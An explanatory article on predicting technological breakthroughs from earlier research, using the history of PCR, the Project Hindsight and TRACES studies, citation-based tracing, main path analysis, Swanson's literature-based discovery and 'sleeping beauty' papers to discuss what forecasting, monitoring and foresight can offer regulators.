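# Predicting technological breakthroughs from earlier research across disciplines, and what this means for regulation

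## What does it mean to predict a breakthrough from earlier research?

Technological forecasting is the attempt to estimate which technologies will appear, when, and with what effects. One branch starts from the research record. Almost every new technology depends on older results, tools and materials, and many of these are described in print years before anyone builds the technology, so it seems that a person who read widely enough might predict it. Historians of invention have tested this idea by working backwards from finished technologies. More recently, computer scientists have trained models on large collections of papers and checked the models' predictions against later papers.

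Even a rough warning of a breakthrough would help governments, because laws take years to write and regulators take years to build up expertise. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the matter urgent, since its capabilities have several times arrived sooner than officials and many researchers expected. But predicting breakthroughs was difficult long before AI, and the history of one laboratory method illustrates most of the difficulty.

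### How the polymerase chain reaction came about

The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, makes enormous numbers of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. A DNA molecule has two strands, each a string of four chemical letters, and every letter on one strand pairs with a fixed partner on the other. A laboratory worker first heats the sample to just below boiling, which separates the strands. As the sample cools, two primers (short synthetic strands, usually 20 to 30 letters long) stick to the DNA at either end of the stretch, one on each strand. An enzyme, DNA polymerase, then lengthens each primer by adding the matching letters. This turns one double strand into two, and the cycle then repeats.

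If every cycle doubles the number of copies, n cycles turn one molecule into 2ⁿ, which is about a thousand after 10 cycles and about a billion after 30. Doubling requires both primers. With only one, the enzyme copies the same original strand each time, so 30 cycles yield about 30 copies.

The earliest ingredient of PCR was DNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA. Arthur Kornberg and his associates discovered it in 1955, according to *The Unusual Origin of the Polymerase Chain Reaction* (1990) by PCR's inventor, the chemist Kary Mullis. The next ingredient came from microbiologists studying life in hot water. In *Thermus aquaticus gen. n. and sp. n., a Nonsporulating Extreme Thermophile*, Brock and Freeze (1969) described a new bacterium from the springs of Yellowstone National Park that grows best at 70 °C. They recorded its shape, its pigment, its diet and the antibiotics that stop it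 growing. The bacterium later became important for copying DNA because its polymerase survives heat that ruins the ordinary enzyme, a property they had no reason to look for.

PCR nearly appeared in 1971. Kjell Kleppe, a researcher in the laboratory of the Nobel laureate Har Gobind Khorana, published a paper with colleagues on "repair replication", which uses polymerase to fill in the missing part of a DNA strand. Near the end of the paper, they sketched a way to copy a short DNA molecule by attaching a primer to each strand and letting the enzyme complete both, which would produce two molecules from one. Adding more enzyme would then repeat the cycle. They showed no results for this. According to *Single-Cell Isolation and Gene Analysis*, a later review, the idea drew little attention, and Mullis reintroduced it a decade later.

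Mullis discovered the polymerase chain reaction by accident. Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company, had hired him in 1979 to make short DNA strands for its other scientists. Within two years a machine was making them faster than anyone could use them, which left him with spare strands and time. On a night drive in April 1983, he was planning an experiment to read a single letter of human DNA, and added a second primer as a check on the first. He worried that stray letters in the sample would spoil the result. He considered destroying them with another enzyme, but wrongly believed that heat could not permanently disable it afterwards. So he decided to use up the stray letters by running the polymerase once beforehand, and realised that this would double the DNA he was trying to read. He had been writing computer programs full of loops, so repeating the step seemed natural. Mullis wrote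 that he would have stopped looking for alternatives if he had known that heat could permanently disable the other enzyme. The planned experiment would not have worked on human DNA in any case.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Polymerase Chain Reaction* (1993), Mullis said there was "not a single unknown in the scheme". Other people had already carried out every step. Even so, he did not copy a small piece of bacterial DNA until 16 December 1983, and a larger Cetus team did not get reliable results from human DNA until November 1984. The polymerase they used, from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, broke down at each heating, so someone had to open the tube and add more in every cycle. It also worked best at 37 °C, a temperature at which primers stick to the wrong places. Only about 1 percent of the DNA in the tube was the intended target, the team's leader, Henry Erlich, told Spahich in *A Not-So-Simple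 Idea*. The Yellowstone bacterium's enzyme solved both problems. With it, Randall Saiki and colleagues multiplied single human genes more than 10 million times, as *Primer-directed enzymatic amplification of DNA with a thermostable DNA polymerase* (1988) reports.

### Four questions inside one prediction

A precursor of a technology is an earlier result, tool or material that the technology depends on. Polymerase, synthetic primers and the hot-spring bacterium are all precursors of PCR. Together they form a precursor chain, although this chain has separate branches, from enzyme chemistry, microbiology and the chemistry of synthetic DNA, that meet only at the end. Someone trying to predict PCR in 1975 would have had to work out which precursors it needed, whether they existed, who would combine them, and when. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer the next.

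The length of the list of ingredients, which looks short and obvious now, depends on what one is predicting. The *E. coli* enzyme was enough to prove that the method worked, but a tool that any laboratory could run on a machine needed a heat-stable enzyme. In 1969, nobody had a reason to classify a paper on Yellowstone bacteria as relevant to DNA copying. Microbiologists of hot springs and molecular biologists were working in weakly connected fields, which rarely cite each other or share authors, journals or concepts. According to the species database GBIF's *Thermus aquaticus Brock & Freeze, 1969*, most molecular biologists probably learned of the bacterium only in the late 1970s or early 1980s, as the source of a different kind of enzyme, one that cuts DNA.

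Most of the ingredients had been public for years, but an ingredient can be in print and still be out of reach for nearly everyone. Mullis wrote that PCR came more than 15 years after all its elements were available, which seems too long. In the same article, he recalled telling the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that in the 1960s synthetic strands had been hard to get and almost no DNA sequences were known. Nobody can design a primer without a known sequence. Khorana's laboratory could make its own strands by 1971, so the delay was about 12 years for one of the best-equipped groups in the world. For an ordinary laboratory, which depended on machines that arrived around 1981, it was perhaps two years.

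Who would combine them was the hardest part to predict. Lederberg told Mullis that he and Kornberg, who discovered the enzyme, had once considered using it to make large quantities of DNA but had not worked out how. Kleppe had the scheme on paper but did not pursue it. Mullis, who carried it through, had avoided molecular biology courses as a student and reached the idea through two mistakes. Most of this comes from his own account, and inventors are fond of such stories, but Lederberg, Kornberg and Kleppe were far better placed than he was to develop the method.

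Even in hindsight, PCR's arrival has no single date. The candidates include Kleppe's sketch in 1971, the idea and the first success in 1983, the first full publication in December 1985, the first commercial machines in 1987 and the heat-stable enzyme paper in 1988. A forecast of "PCR by 1984" would be right or wrong depending on which of these counts. Small accidents also affect timing more than they affect the answers to the other questions. Without Mullis, someone else might well have found PCR within a few years, since many laboratories had primers and polymerase by then, but this can't be tested.

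### Looking backward and looking forward

The account above is an example of backward tracing, which starts from a finished technology and identifies the research behind it. Investigators can do this systematically, for instance by counting the citation steps between a patent and the nearest scientific paper. Forward prediction, which forecasts later advances using only what was known at a given date, is harder because the forecaster must judge which research matters without a finished technology to trace back from.

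On the Monday after his drive, Mullis went to the library to find out whether anyone had tried the idea. He found nothing, although Kleppe's paper had been in print for 12 years. Mullis was a motivated chemist who knew exactly what he was looking for, and he still missed the closest precursor, probably because it was a few sentences at the end of a paper about something else. Somebody searching in 1975, without the idea in mind, would have had much less to go on.

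A jury later had to decide nearly the same question. The chemical company DuPont sued Cetus in 1989, claiming that the papers from Khorana's laboratory had already described PCR. Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006) describe the case in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*. A patent examiner judged the older techniques too "indefinite and uncertain" to have made PCR obvious, and noted that the papers never mentioned exponential copying. The court could also consider the failure of others to produce the invention, and the gap of nearly 15 years after Khorana's work counted in Cetus's favour. Kornberg, who had discovered the enzyme, testified for DuPont, but in February 1991 the jury unanimously upheld the patents. Patent law asks whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person at the time, but courts have to answer in hindsight.

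Other inventions have equally untidy histories. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) describes how Osamu Shimomura collected jellyfish from the 1960s on to learn why they glow. Decades later, the protein responsible became a standard label for watching living cells. The report also describes a toughened glass that Corning unveiled in 1961, shelved in 1971 for lack of buyers, and revived in 2007 for the iPhone. The glass had existed for decades before there was a product that needed it. The Council concluded that nobody can predict all the outcomes of basic research, or all the kinds of knowledge that a future innovation will draw on.

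A forecast can be useful without meeting the demanding standard of "all," however. Such stories are also weak evidence for or against predictability, because each one ends in success and research that led nowhere is rarely written up this way. Judging a forecasting method requires the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all the cases where it could have occurred. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a committee in 1975 had listed 1,000 promising combinations of laboratory techniques, and 10 of them had become major methods within a decade. The base rate would be 1 percent. A forecaster whose picks succeeded five times as often would have real skill, but 95 percent of those picks would still fail.

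A list of a thousand techniques contains 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible sets of three. PCR needed at least polymerase, two primers and a cycle of heating and cooling. The fact that these ingredients were public is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have picked them out beforehand.

### Two meanings of "breakthrough"

A breakthrough is an advance that opens a new capability, but researchers who study many breakthroughs at once need something they can count. Some count the first combinations of separate ideas, while others count later impact, such as citations or use.

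PCR scores very differently on the two measures. The combination arguably first appeared in 1971, when it had almost no effect, but its impact dates from the late 1980s. In 1988 the Institute for Scientific Information, which tracks citations, ranked PCR the second hottest area in science, behind high-temperature superconductors, as Grissom reported in *PCR Expands, Creates Revolution*. Between those dates, people who knew of the combination could not foresee its impact. Mullis recalled that Cetus's patent attorney was the first of perhaps a hundred people he explained PCR to who agreed that it was significant. The company's president told the attorney not to pursue it at the expense of more important things. *Nature* rejected Mullis's paper on the theory as merely technical and unoriginal, according to Fore and colleagues, and *Science* rejected it too.

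A method that predicts well which ideas researchers will combine next may predict poorly which combinations will matter. Regulators usually need the second prediction, since most new combinations change nothing outside the laboratory.

### Forecasting, monitoring and foresight

People use "prediction" for three activities that help governments in different ways. One is forecasting, which attaches a probability or a date to an event. A regulator can use a forecast only if the event is defined precisely enough to check later. For example, someone could check "by 1990 a laboratory will copy a single human gene a million times in a day", but not "a revolution in genetics". The regulator also needs to know how well the same forecaster or method has done on similar questions.

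Monitoring means tracking which ingredients are already available, who holds them and what they can do together. It doesn't require predicting the future. For about two and a half years, from April 1983 to a conference talk in October 1985, Cetus had a working or nearly working version of PCR that no one could have found by reading journals. Fore and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the difficulty of making the method work, and some of it to the company's wish to file patents before publishing. A government that monitored only published research would have learned of PCR at the end of that period. To monitor effectively, regulators need access to unpublished work and staff who can recognise what it shows.

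Foresight means preparing for several possible futures without committing to one. The National Research Council recommends a similar approach to research policy, urging the United States to support basic science in every major area so that it is ready to use discoveries made elsewhere. A justice ministry in 1983 could not have known about PCR, but it could have asked what courts would do if laboratories learned to identify people from a trace of damaged DNA, and begun work on rules for storing samples and preventing contamination. Within a few years Erlich was presenting PCR results from degraded DNA in a criminal case, and those rules would have been just as useful if another technique had come first. A regulator needs foresight to produce plans, legal powers and trained people that would be useful in more than one future. This eases the familiar problem that early rules rest on too little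 knowledge and late ones face an established industry. Foresight also costs money, some of it spent on futures that never arrive, and it is harder to evaluate than a forecast, because a sensible precaution against something that did not happen looks much like a waste.

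## How are technologies traced back to the research they depend on?

PCR's history comes from one inventor's recollections, a patent trial and a handful of papers, and a single case cannot show what is typical. In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to find out what is typical by tracing many technologies, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about the kind of research that technology depends on. Researchers who trace technologies today have databases of millions of citations, but they still face most of the choices that the two agencies made differently.

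### Twenty weapons and 710 events

By the mid-1960s, the US Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology since World War II, and it wanted to know what that money had produced. Its study, Project Hindsight, covered 20 military systems, including the Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. According to the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), a team of experienced scientists and engineers went through each system's design with its developers, looking for anything the older equipment had lacked. They asked the engineer who had used each new feature where it came from, and the engineer named a document or a person. They then traced the idea from that source to earlier ones until they reached whoever had first had it.

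The teams recorded each contribution as an "event", meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They had about three months per system. The project took around 40 years of staff time and yielded 710 events. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed it, estimated that a fuller search would have found two to three times as many. He worked backwards from the systems, rather than asking researchers how their work had been used, because pilot studies had shown that researchers, especially those doing basic research, seldom know most of its later uses.

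Of the 710 events, 91 percent were technology, such as developing a new material or showing that a new kind of component could do its job. The other 9 percent were science. The teams divided science into directed research, which sets out to solve a given problem, and undirected research, which sets out to extend knowledge. In 98 percent of the science events, the scientist had a practical problem in mind, so only one or two of the 710 events were undirected research.

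Science often came after the technology it helped. Engineers were already using radar, propellers and rocket engines when they ran into problems, and scientists then worked out the causes. For example, noisy torpedo propellers led to research on cavitation (bubbles forming in fast-moving water), which led to quieter propellers. Many of these cases therefore don't fit a chain of precursors that runs straight from discovery to application.

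For forecasting, the timing of the events matters at least as much as their type. About 41 percent of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60 percent of those behind Minuteman II, happened after engineers had begun developing the system. In at least three projects, including Lance, development had gone ahead on mistaken assurances that all the necessary knowledge was available. Isenson's explanation was that designers extrapolate from what they have built before, and have to extrapolate further for a more advanced system. Even these designers, who were best placed to list the precursors of their own product only a few years ahead, missed a large part of them.

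Asking other experts would not always have helped. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering looked more closely at a sample of important scientific events and found that colleagues had known about the approach that eventually succeeded but had disagreed sharply about its merit. The person behind it had to break with them and find new funding.

### The opposite answer

Hindsight's first results, published in 1966, were unwelcome at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of the basic research in American universities. The NSF commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites, and matrix isolation,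 which traps unstable molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them.

TRACES classified about 70 percent of its events as "non-mission" research, which scientists do to understand something, with no application in mind. About 20 percent were research aimed at an application, and 10 percent were development. Non-mission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The researchers traced ferrites, the magnetic ceramics that stored data in early computers, back to 1895 work in crystal chemistry that could not have been aimed at computer memory. The trail then passes through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years. Relevant work becomes much more frequent in the 1930s, and the trail ends with the first commercial use of ferrites in computers in the early 1950s.

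### Why the two studies disagreed

The time window is part of the explanation. Hindsight's teams generally stopped at 1945, though they included some science from as early as 1935, while the TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. Hindsight found that directed research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon and that undirected research could take 20 years or more, so a window of about 20 years was bound to miss much of the undirected work. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that Hindsight's results supported no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. Isenson added that counting every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems would have given a total far higher than 710.

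TRACES gives enough detail to estimate roughly how much the window mattered. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 percent of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. If TRACES had ignored everything older than that, then out of every 100 events it would have kept 21 of the 70 non-mission events, about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented ones and at most all 10 of the development ones. The non-mission share would have dropped from 70 percent to about half (21 out of 43). That is a big change from the choice of dates alone, but half is still far above Hindsight's fraction of 1 percent. There is also some evidence that Hindsight's window suited its subject. For most of the weapons, events became rarer towards the early edge of the window, which would be unexpected if many more had happened just before it.

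The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES. Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with a predecessor and counted only what had changed. They counted some 50 advances between Minuteman I and Minuteman II, but not the physics that both missiles relied on. TRACES followed new kinds of products and stopped at the moment of innovation, before the years of engineering improvement in which Hindsight's teams found many of their events.

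The typical weapon drew on 100 to 150 postwar contributions, none of which accounted for much of the improvement on its own. Isenson thought this pattern would probably not hold for the first atomic bomb, where a few discoveries by physicists such as Einstein and Fermi seemed to explain the result. Breakthroughs are more like the bomb or the pill than the second version of a missile, so TRACES is probably the better guide to them, though it covers only five examples.

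The two studies also classified similar work differently. Hindsight counted measuring a material's properties as technology if a designer needed the numbers. TRACES classified work by its motivation, and the researchers who traced each innovation judged motivation in their own way. If a chemist measured the magnetism of a new ceramic out of curiosity, TRACES might have classified the work as non-mission research and Hindsight might have classified it as technology.

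Both results are percentages of events, so a minor improvement in welding counts as much as a discovery in physics. Isenson defended this equal weighting with the example of the transistor, which would have been little use in a missile's computer if the capacitors had stayed large and leaky and the power had still come from lead batteries. That is a fair point about building a missile, where every part has to work, but it is less convincing as a measure of importance. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way of reaching a goal in only two cases, the thermal battery and the transistor with its solid-state relatives. Anyone who wanted early warning of large changes would care more about those two cases than about most of the other events combined.

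Both studies gave their sponsors answers that suited them. The Defense Department faced the argument that civilian agencies could supply the science it needed. Hindsight's teams, drawn largely from the department's own staff, found that it had directly or indirectly funded 94 percent of the events, although it had paid for only about 60 percent of the relevant national research. NSF staff worked closely with the TRACES researchers. One agency could also put pressure on the other. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* in 1966 that a draft of Hindsight's first report had called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". After the NSF and the White House's science office expressed concern, the published version said that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented.

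Even without bad faith, the evidence was uneven before anyone interpreted it, because companies were happy to give Hindsight's teams documents about their part in Minuteman, while government laboratories often lacked the time or the records to do the same. The method gave fairly consistent results when people followed the same rules. Two teams traced the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One examined almost 40 percent more events than the other, but its list included about 90 percent of the other team's events, and the two lists broke down in nearly the same way by funder, laboratory and cost. A third team using TRACES's rules might have reached different conclusions about the same torpedo.

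### Counting the steps between patents and papers

Expert tracing is slow and relies on the memories of people who were there. Tracing citations takes less work. Patents cite earlier patents and often scientific papers, and papers cite earlier papers, so a computer can follow the links and no interviews are needed.

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, used citations to trace links between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. They measured each patent's distance from the scientific literature in citation steps. A patent that cites a paper directly has a distance of 1. Otherwise, its distance is one more than the smallest distance among the patents it cites. Similarly, a paper cited by a patent has a distance of 1, and a paper cited only by other papers has a distance one more than the smallest distance among those papers. A patent or paper with no such chain of citations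 is unconnected.

By this measure, 61 percent of patents connect back to at least one earlier paper. Among papers that have been cited at least once, 80 percent connect forward to at least one later patent. Connected patents and papers are typically two to four steps from the other side. The delay between paper and patent ranges from about 7 years for direct links to about 20 years for distant ones. Patents on artificial intelligence are among the closest to science, while papers in mathematics are among the furthest from patents. Patents and papers that are directly linked also tend to have more impact within their own domains.

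These figures are consistent with TRACES. Most cited research lies upstream of some patent, and the delays are long enough that a 20-year window would cut off many of the longer chains. But a connection to a patent is weak evidence, because citation chains multiply so fast that they soon reach almost everything.

The growth in the number of linked papers is easiest to see by following citations forwards from the original research. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* (Onken, Miklos and Aragon, 2020) starts with 18,197 papers published between 1980 and 1984 that acknowledged money from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a US funder of basic biomedical research. About 760,000 later papers cited these, and 8.4 million cited those later papers. About 335,000 patents cited at least one paper from the three generations. Those patents protected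 774 drug products, or 72 percent of all approved products for which patent information was available.

Nearly three-quarters of these drugs can be linked to five years of one institute's grants, but the links don't show that the drugs depended on those grants. Onken and colleagues stopped at three generations because the original research becomes more tangential with each further step, and they said they aimed to discover outcomes rather than measure them precisely. The direct links are more modest, with patents citing about 18 percent of the original papers. Among papers old enough to have 20 years of follow-up, the original group drew fewer patent citations at first than later generations did, but kept drawing them for longer and eventually overtook the third generation, so an assessment after five years would have undervalued the institute's research.

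The same growth explains the size of two well-known maps of drug development. Williams and colleagues (2015), in *From Scientific Discovery to Cures*, traced the citations behind ipilimumab, a cancer drug that releases a brake on the immune system, and ivacaftor, which corrects a faulty protein in some people with cystic fibrosis. The ipilimumab map includes about 7,000 scientists whose work spans 100 years, and the ivacaftor map includes about 2,900 over 60 years.

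The maps are good evidence that a modern drug depends on a very broad body of earlier research, and that almost nobody in the early decades could have been aiming at it. The totals call for more caution because they depend on how many generations of citations the mapmakers include, much as Hindsight's totals depended on its starting date. They also include every cited author, even if the drug could have been developed without that author's paper.

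### Finding the main path

Main path analysis picks out the important routes through a citation network, which can contain thousands of papers. Hummon and Doreian (1989) proposed the method in *Connectivity in a Citation Network* and tried it out on 40 events in the history of DNA research. It scores each citation by how many paths through the network include it. They suggested several ways of counting these paths, and the version below is a simple one that later researchers adopted.

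Take six papers, A to F, and draw an arrow from each paper to every later paper that cites it: A→C, B→C, C→D, D→E, D→F and B→F. A and B cite nothing else in the network, so they are its sources. Nothing cites E or F, so they are its ends. Five routes lead from a source to an end:

- A→C→D→E
- A→C→D→F
- B→C→D→E
- B→C→D→F
- B→F

Four of the five use the link C→D, which makes it the most important link in the network.

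A network of millions of papers has too many routes to list, but each link can be scored without listing them. The score is the number of routes that reach the link's start from any source, multiplied by the number that lead from the link's end to any end of the network. If two routes reach C, from A and B, and two lead onwards from D, to E and F, then C→D scores 2 × 2 = 4. A source counts as having one route in, and an end of the network as having one route out.

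| Link | Routes reaching its start | Routes leading on from its end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B→C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C→D | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D→E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D→F | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B→F | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The main path follows the highest-scoring links from a source to an end. In this network it must go through C→D, but the links on either side have tied scores, so the analyst could report any one of the four longer routes or all of them.

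Main path analysis is good at recovering the sequence of papers through which most later work in a field passes, but poor at detecting a single link from an unexpected field. Suppose that F is the breakthrough and B comes from a distant field. The link B→F may be what made F possible, yet it has the lowest score in the table. A paper on hot-spring bacteria would also have scored low in an early map of PCR. The method therefore suits someone who wants to understand how an established field developed, while someone looking for the next surprising combination may learn more from the low-scoring links.

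### What a citation leaves out

All of these methods treat a citation as a sign that a technology depends on earlier work, but citations are weak evidence of dependence. A citation shows only that someone thought the earlier work was relevant. Researchers cite papers to give credit, to disagree or to satisfy a reviewer, while patent applicants and examiners cite earlier work partly to show what is new. Research is a necessary precursor if the technology could not have been developed without it, and establishing that requires a judgment about what would have happened if the research had not been done.

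The arrows in the six-paper network look the same whether F needed both B and D or could have managed with either. Forecasters need to know which, because a technology that needs both results has to wait for the later one, and a delay to either can hold it up. If either will do, the technology can arrive as soon as the first is ready, and blocking one route achieves little. Expert tracers can at least ask the engineers whether both were needed.

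Citations also miss many of the ideas a technology depends on. Missile designers don't cite Newton, and engineers in Hindsight often learned their science from university courses and handbooks. Much of the rest reached them by word of mouth. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering recorded how ideas had reached the people who used them. Publications and reports carried the idea in 53 percent of cases for scientific research, but in only 21 percent for design work, where personal contact accounted for the other 79 percent. The figures come from American defence laboratories before the internet, and the balance may have shifted since. But they suggest that citations capture fewer of these links as research approaches a working product, which is when a government would most like to trace them.

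The records also have gaps. Onken and colleagues warn that authors do not always acknowledge their grants, that some patents refer to papers too vaguely for anyone to identify them, and that patent information was available for only 16 percent of the drug products on the official US list.

### Starting from successes

Backward tracing also starts from technologies that worked, a problem that better records would not solve. Isenson acknowledged that in Hindsight "only successes were studied". He had no comparison group of failures, and argued that failure is very hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, yet its programme was one of the richest sources of technology for other weapons. Research that disproves a hypothesis may also be as valuable as research that confirms one.

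Tracing only successful technologies back to their research cannot show what distinguishes that research from work that never led to a technology. *Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?* (Cao and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by starting from ideas instead of products. It follows more than 450,000 new scientific concepts, defined as phrases that emerged in paper abstracts between 1995 and 2014, and checks which later appeared in patents. About 2.7 percent did.

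The 2.7 percent figure is compatible with the finding that 80 percent of cited papers connect to a patent, because the two measure different things. The 80 percent counts papers linked to a patent by a citation chain of any length, even if the original idea was lost along the way, whereas the 2.7 percent counts only concepts that themselves appear in a patent. Neither figure measures how many technologies succeed. A phrase can appear in a patent for a product that nobody ever makes, and some of the newer concepts had little time to reach a patent, given delays of 7 to 20 years.

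A low base rate like this can make a pattern found by backward tracing nearly useless as a warning. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 percent of the concepts that reached patents had first spread quickly to a second field, but so had 30 percent of those that never reached one. Someone who studied only the patented concepts would think rapid spread was an excellent sign. Out of 100,000 concepts, 2,700 reach patents, and 2,430 of those spread quickly. But 29,190 of the other 97,300 also spread quickly. A forecaster who picked every concept that spread quickly would be right only about 8 percent of the time, far below 90 percent, though almost three times as often as one who picked at random.

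## Why do related results in separate fields go unnoticed?

Following citations reveals only the links that someone has already made. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, pointed out that two sets of published results may yield a new conclusion when combined, even if no one has ever read them together. Suppose one set reports that A affects B, the other reports that B affects C, and the researchers behind each set don't read the other. The conclusion that A may affect C then goes unnoticed, although the evidence for it is published. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

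Besides conclusions that no one has drawn, *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists other forms of unnoticed knowledge, including published refutations that a hypothesis's supporters have missed and separate pieces of weak evidence that become convincing only when someone combines them.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

In Raynaud's disease, cold narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes so sharply that the skin turns white and numb. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, Swanson started from the disease and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red blood cells. He then searched the literature on these blood properties for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based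 discovery workflow* describes a similar link through platelets, the cell fragments that start clots. Platelets clump too readily in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces the clumping. So fish oil (A) might relieve Raynaud's (C) by changing the blood (B).

A clinical trial soon tested the idea. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. They then exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, benefited. In 5 of the 11 of these patients on fish oil, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack at one of the follow-up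 tests, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

This is encouraging for Swanson, but the trial was so small that one or two patients could have changed the result. The doctors also measured blood flow and pressure in the fingers, so the trial supports the link from A to C without showing that viscosity explains it. They said they tried fish oil because it helps blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, and the abstract does not mention Swanson. Medical researchers may have been about to find the link through different reasoning.

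### Searching for missing links

Swanson went on to propose links between magnesium and migraine, and between the amino acid arginine and a growth hormone messenger called somatomedin C. His method, which became known as literature-based discovery, has an "open" form for someone who knows only the problem:

1. Collect the papers on the problem, C, and list the terms that recur in them. These are the candidates for B.
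2. For each B, collect papers that do not mention C, and list the substances or methods in them. These are the candidates for A.
3. Discard every A that already appears in papers alongside C.
4. Rank the remaining candidates, for instance by how many different B terms connect them to C.
5. Read the papers behind the best ones and decide whether the argument holds.

In the "closed" form, the searcher already suspects a particular A and looks for B terms that the two literatures share. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes how Swanson did this using the titles in MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers.

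The open search produces a very large number of candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that a disease has 200 B terms and each leads to 500 substances. That makes up to 100,000 candidate paths. If only 20 are real, a filter that removes 99 percent of the false ones still leaves about 1,000 of them. Broad terms such as "blood" add to the problem because they connect almost everything, but a search that drops them may also lose the useful link.

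Many of the false leads consist of two true statements. A may affect B only at doses nobody could take, or B may matter in only some patients. B may also be a result of C rather than a cause. If Raynaud's itself thickened the blood, thinning the blood would not necessarily help the fingers. Computers are good at the first four steps of the search, but until recently only a specialist could do the fifth.

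It is also hard to tell how well such systems work. A program that "rediscovers" fish oil proves little if its designers knew the answer. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) notes that several reviews have found the evaluation of literature-based discovery weak, and that researchers have responded with backtests, in which the system is given only papers from before a cutoff date. Statistical link prediction, which forecasts new connections across whole fields, relies on the same kind of test. But a backtest counts a proposed link as correct only if it appears in later papers, so a true link that everyone continued to overlook, the kind Swanson was looking for, counts as an error.

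### Why the gap stays open

Related results in separate fields go unnoticed partly because researchers have no reason to look for them. People usually find papers by following references or searching for familiar words, and neither works when two fields share no references and use different words for the same thing. A Raynaud's specialist in 1985 needed to read only a few papers on fish oil, but had no reason to pick those few. The sheer number of papers, which is the usual explanation, also matters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues that hypotheses connecting such results stay invisible because no human can read and integrate all the relevant papers.

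Some researchers may also be less interested in a distant idea even when they are shown it. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, research group leaders rated joint projects proposed by an AI system called SciMuse, and their interest fell as the partner's field got further from their own. However, every rater was one of the two proposed partners, so the ideas may have been worse or the raters may have understood them less well. Swanson's work had a similar problem with its audience. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) found that it had drawn significant attention in library and information science, but that field could not test a treatment for Raynaud's.

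### Papers that wait

Delayed recognition occurs when a paper draws few citations for years and then suddenly draws many. Researchers call such a paper a "sleeping beauty". Early studies identified these papers using arbitrary cutoffs for how long citations stayed low and how sharply they then rose. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the cutoffs with a single score, the beauty coefficient.

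To calculate it, draw a graph of a paper's citations per year and a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual count, and divide it by the count (or by 1 if the count is zero). The sum of these values is the coefficient, B:

B = sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m

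Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, m is the peak year and ℓₜ is the height of the line in year t. Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years (t = 0 to 9) and then peaks at 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so B = 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the paper had received 5 citations a year from year 1 to year 9, B would be 9. If its citations had followed the line, B would be 0.

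Ke and colleagues scored 22 million papers and found that the scores form a continuous range with a long tail, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Chance does not explain the tail. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping them in time order, the highest score was 30, while one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

One of the sleepers was a 1977 paper by the anthropologist Wayne Zachary on how a karate club split in two after a quarrel. It included a map of the members' friendships. Few people cited it until 2002, when Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used the map to test a method for finding communities in networks. Researchers could check an algorithm's result against the club's actual split, and the map became a standard test in network science.

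Such a move between fields is typical. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, about 80 percent received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Such moves sometimes have military consequences, as when American engineers used a Soviet paper on diffraction to design stealth aircraft.

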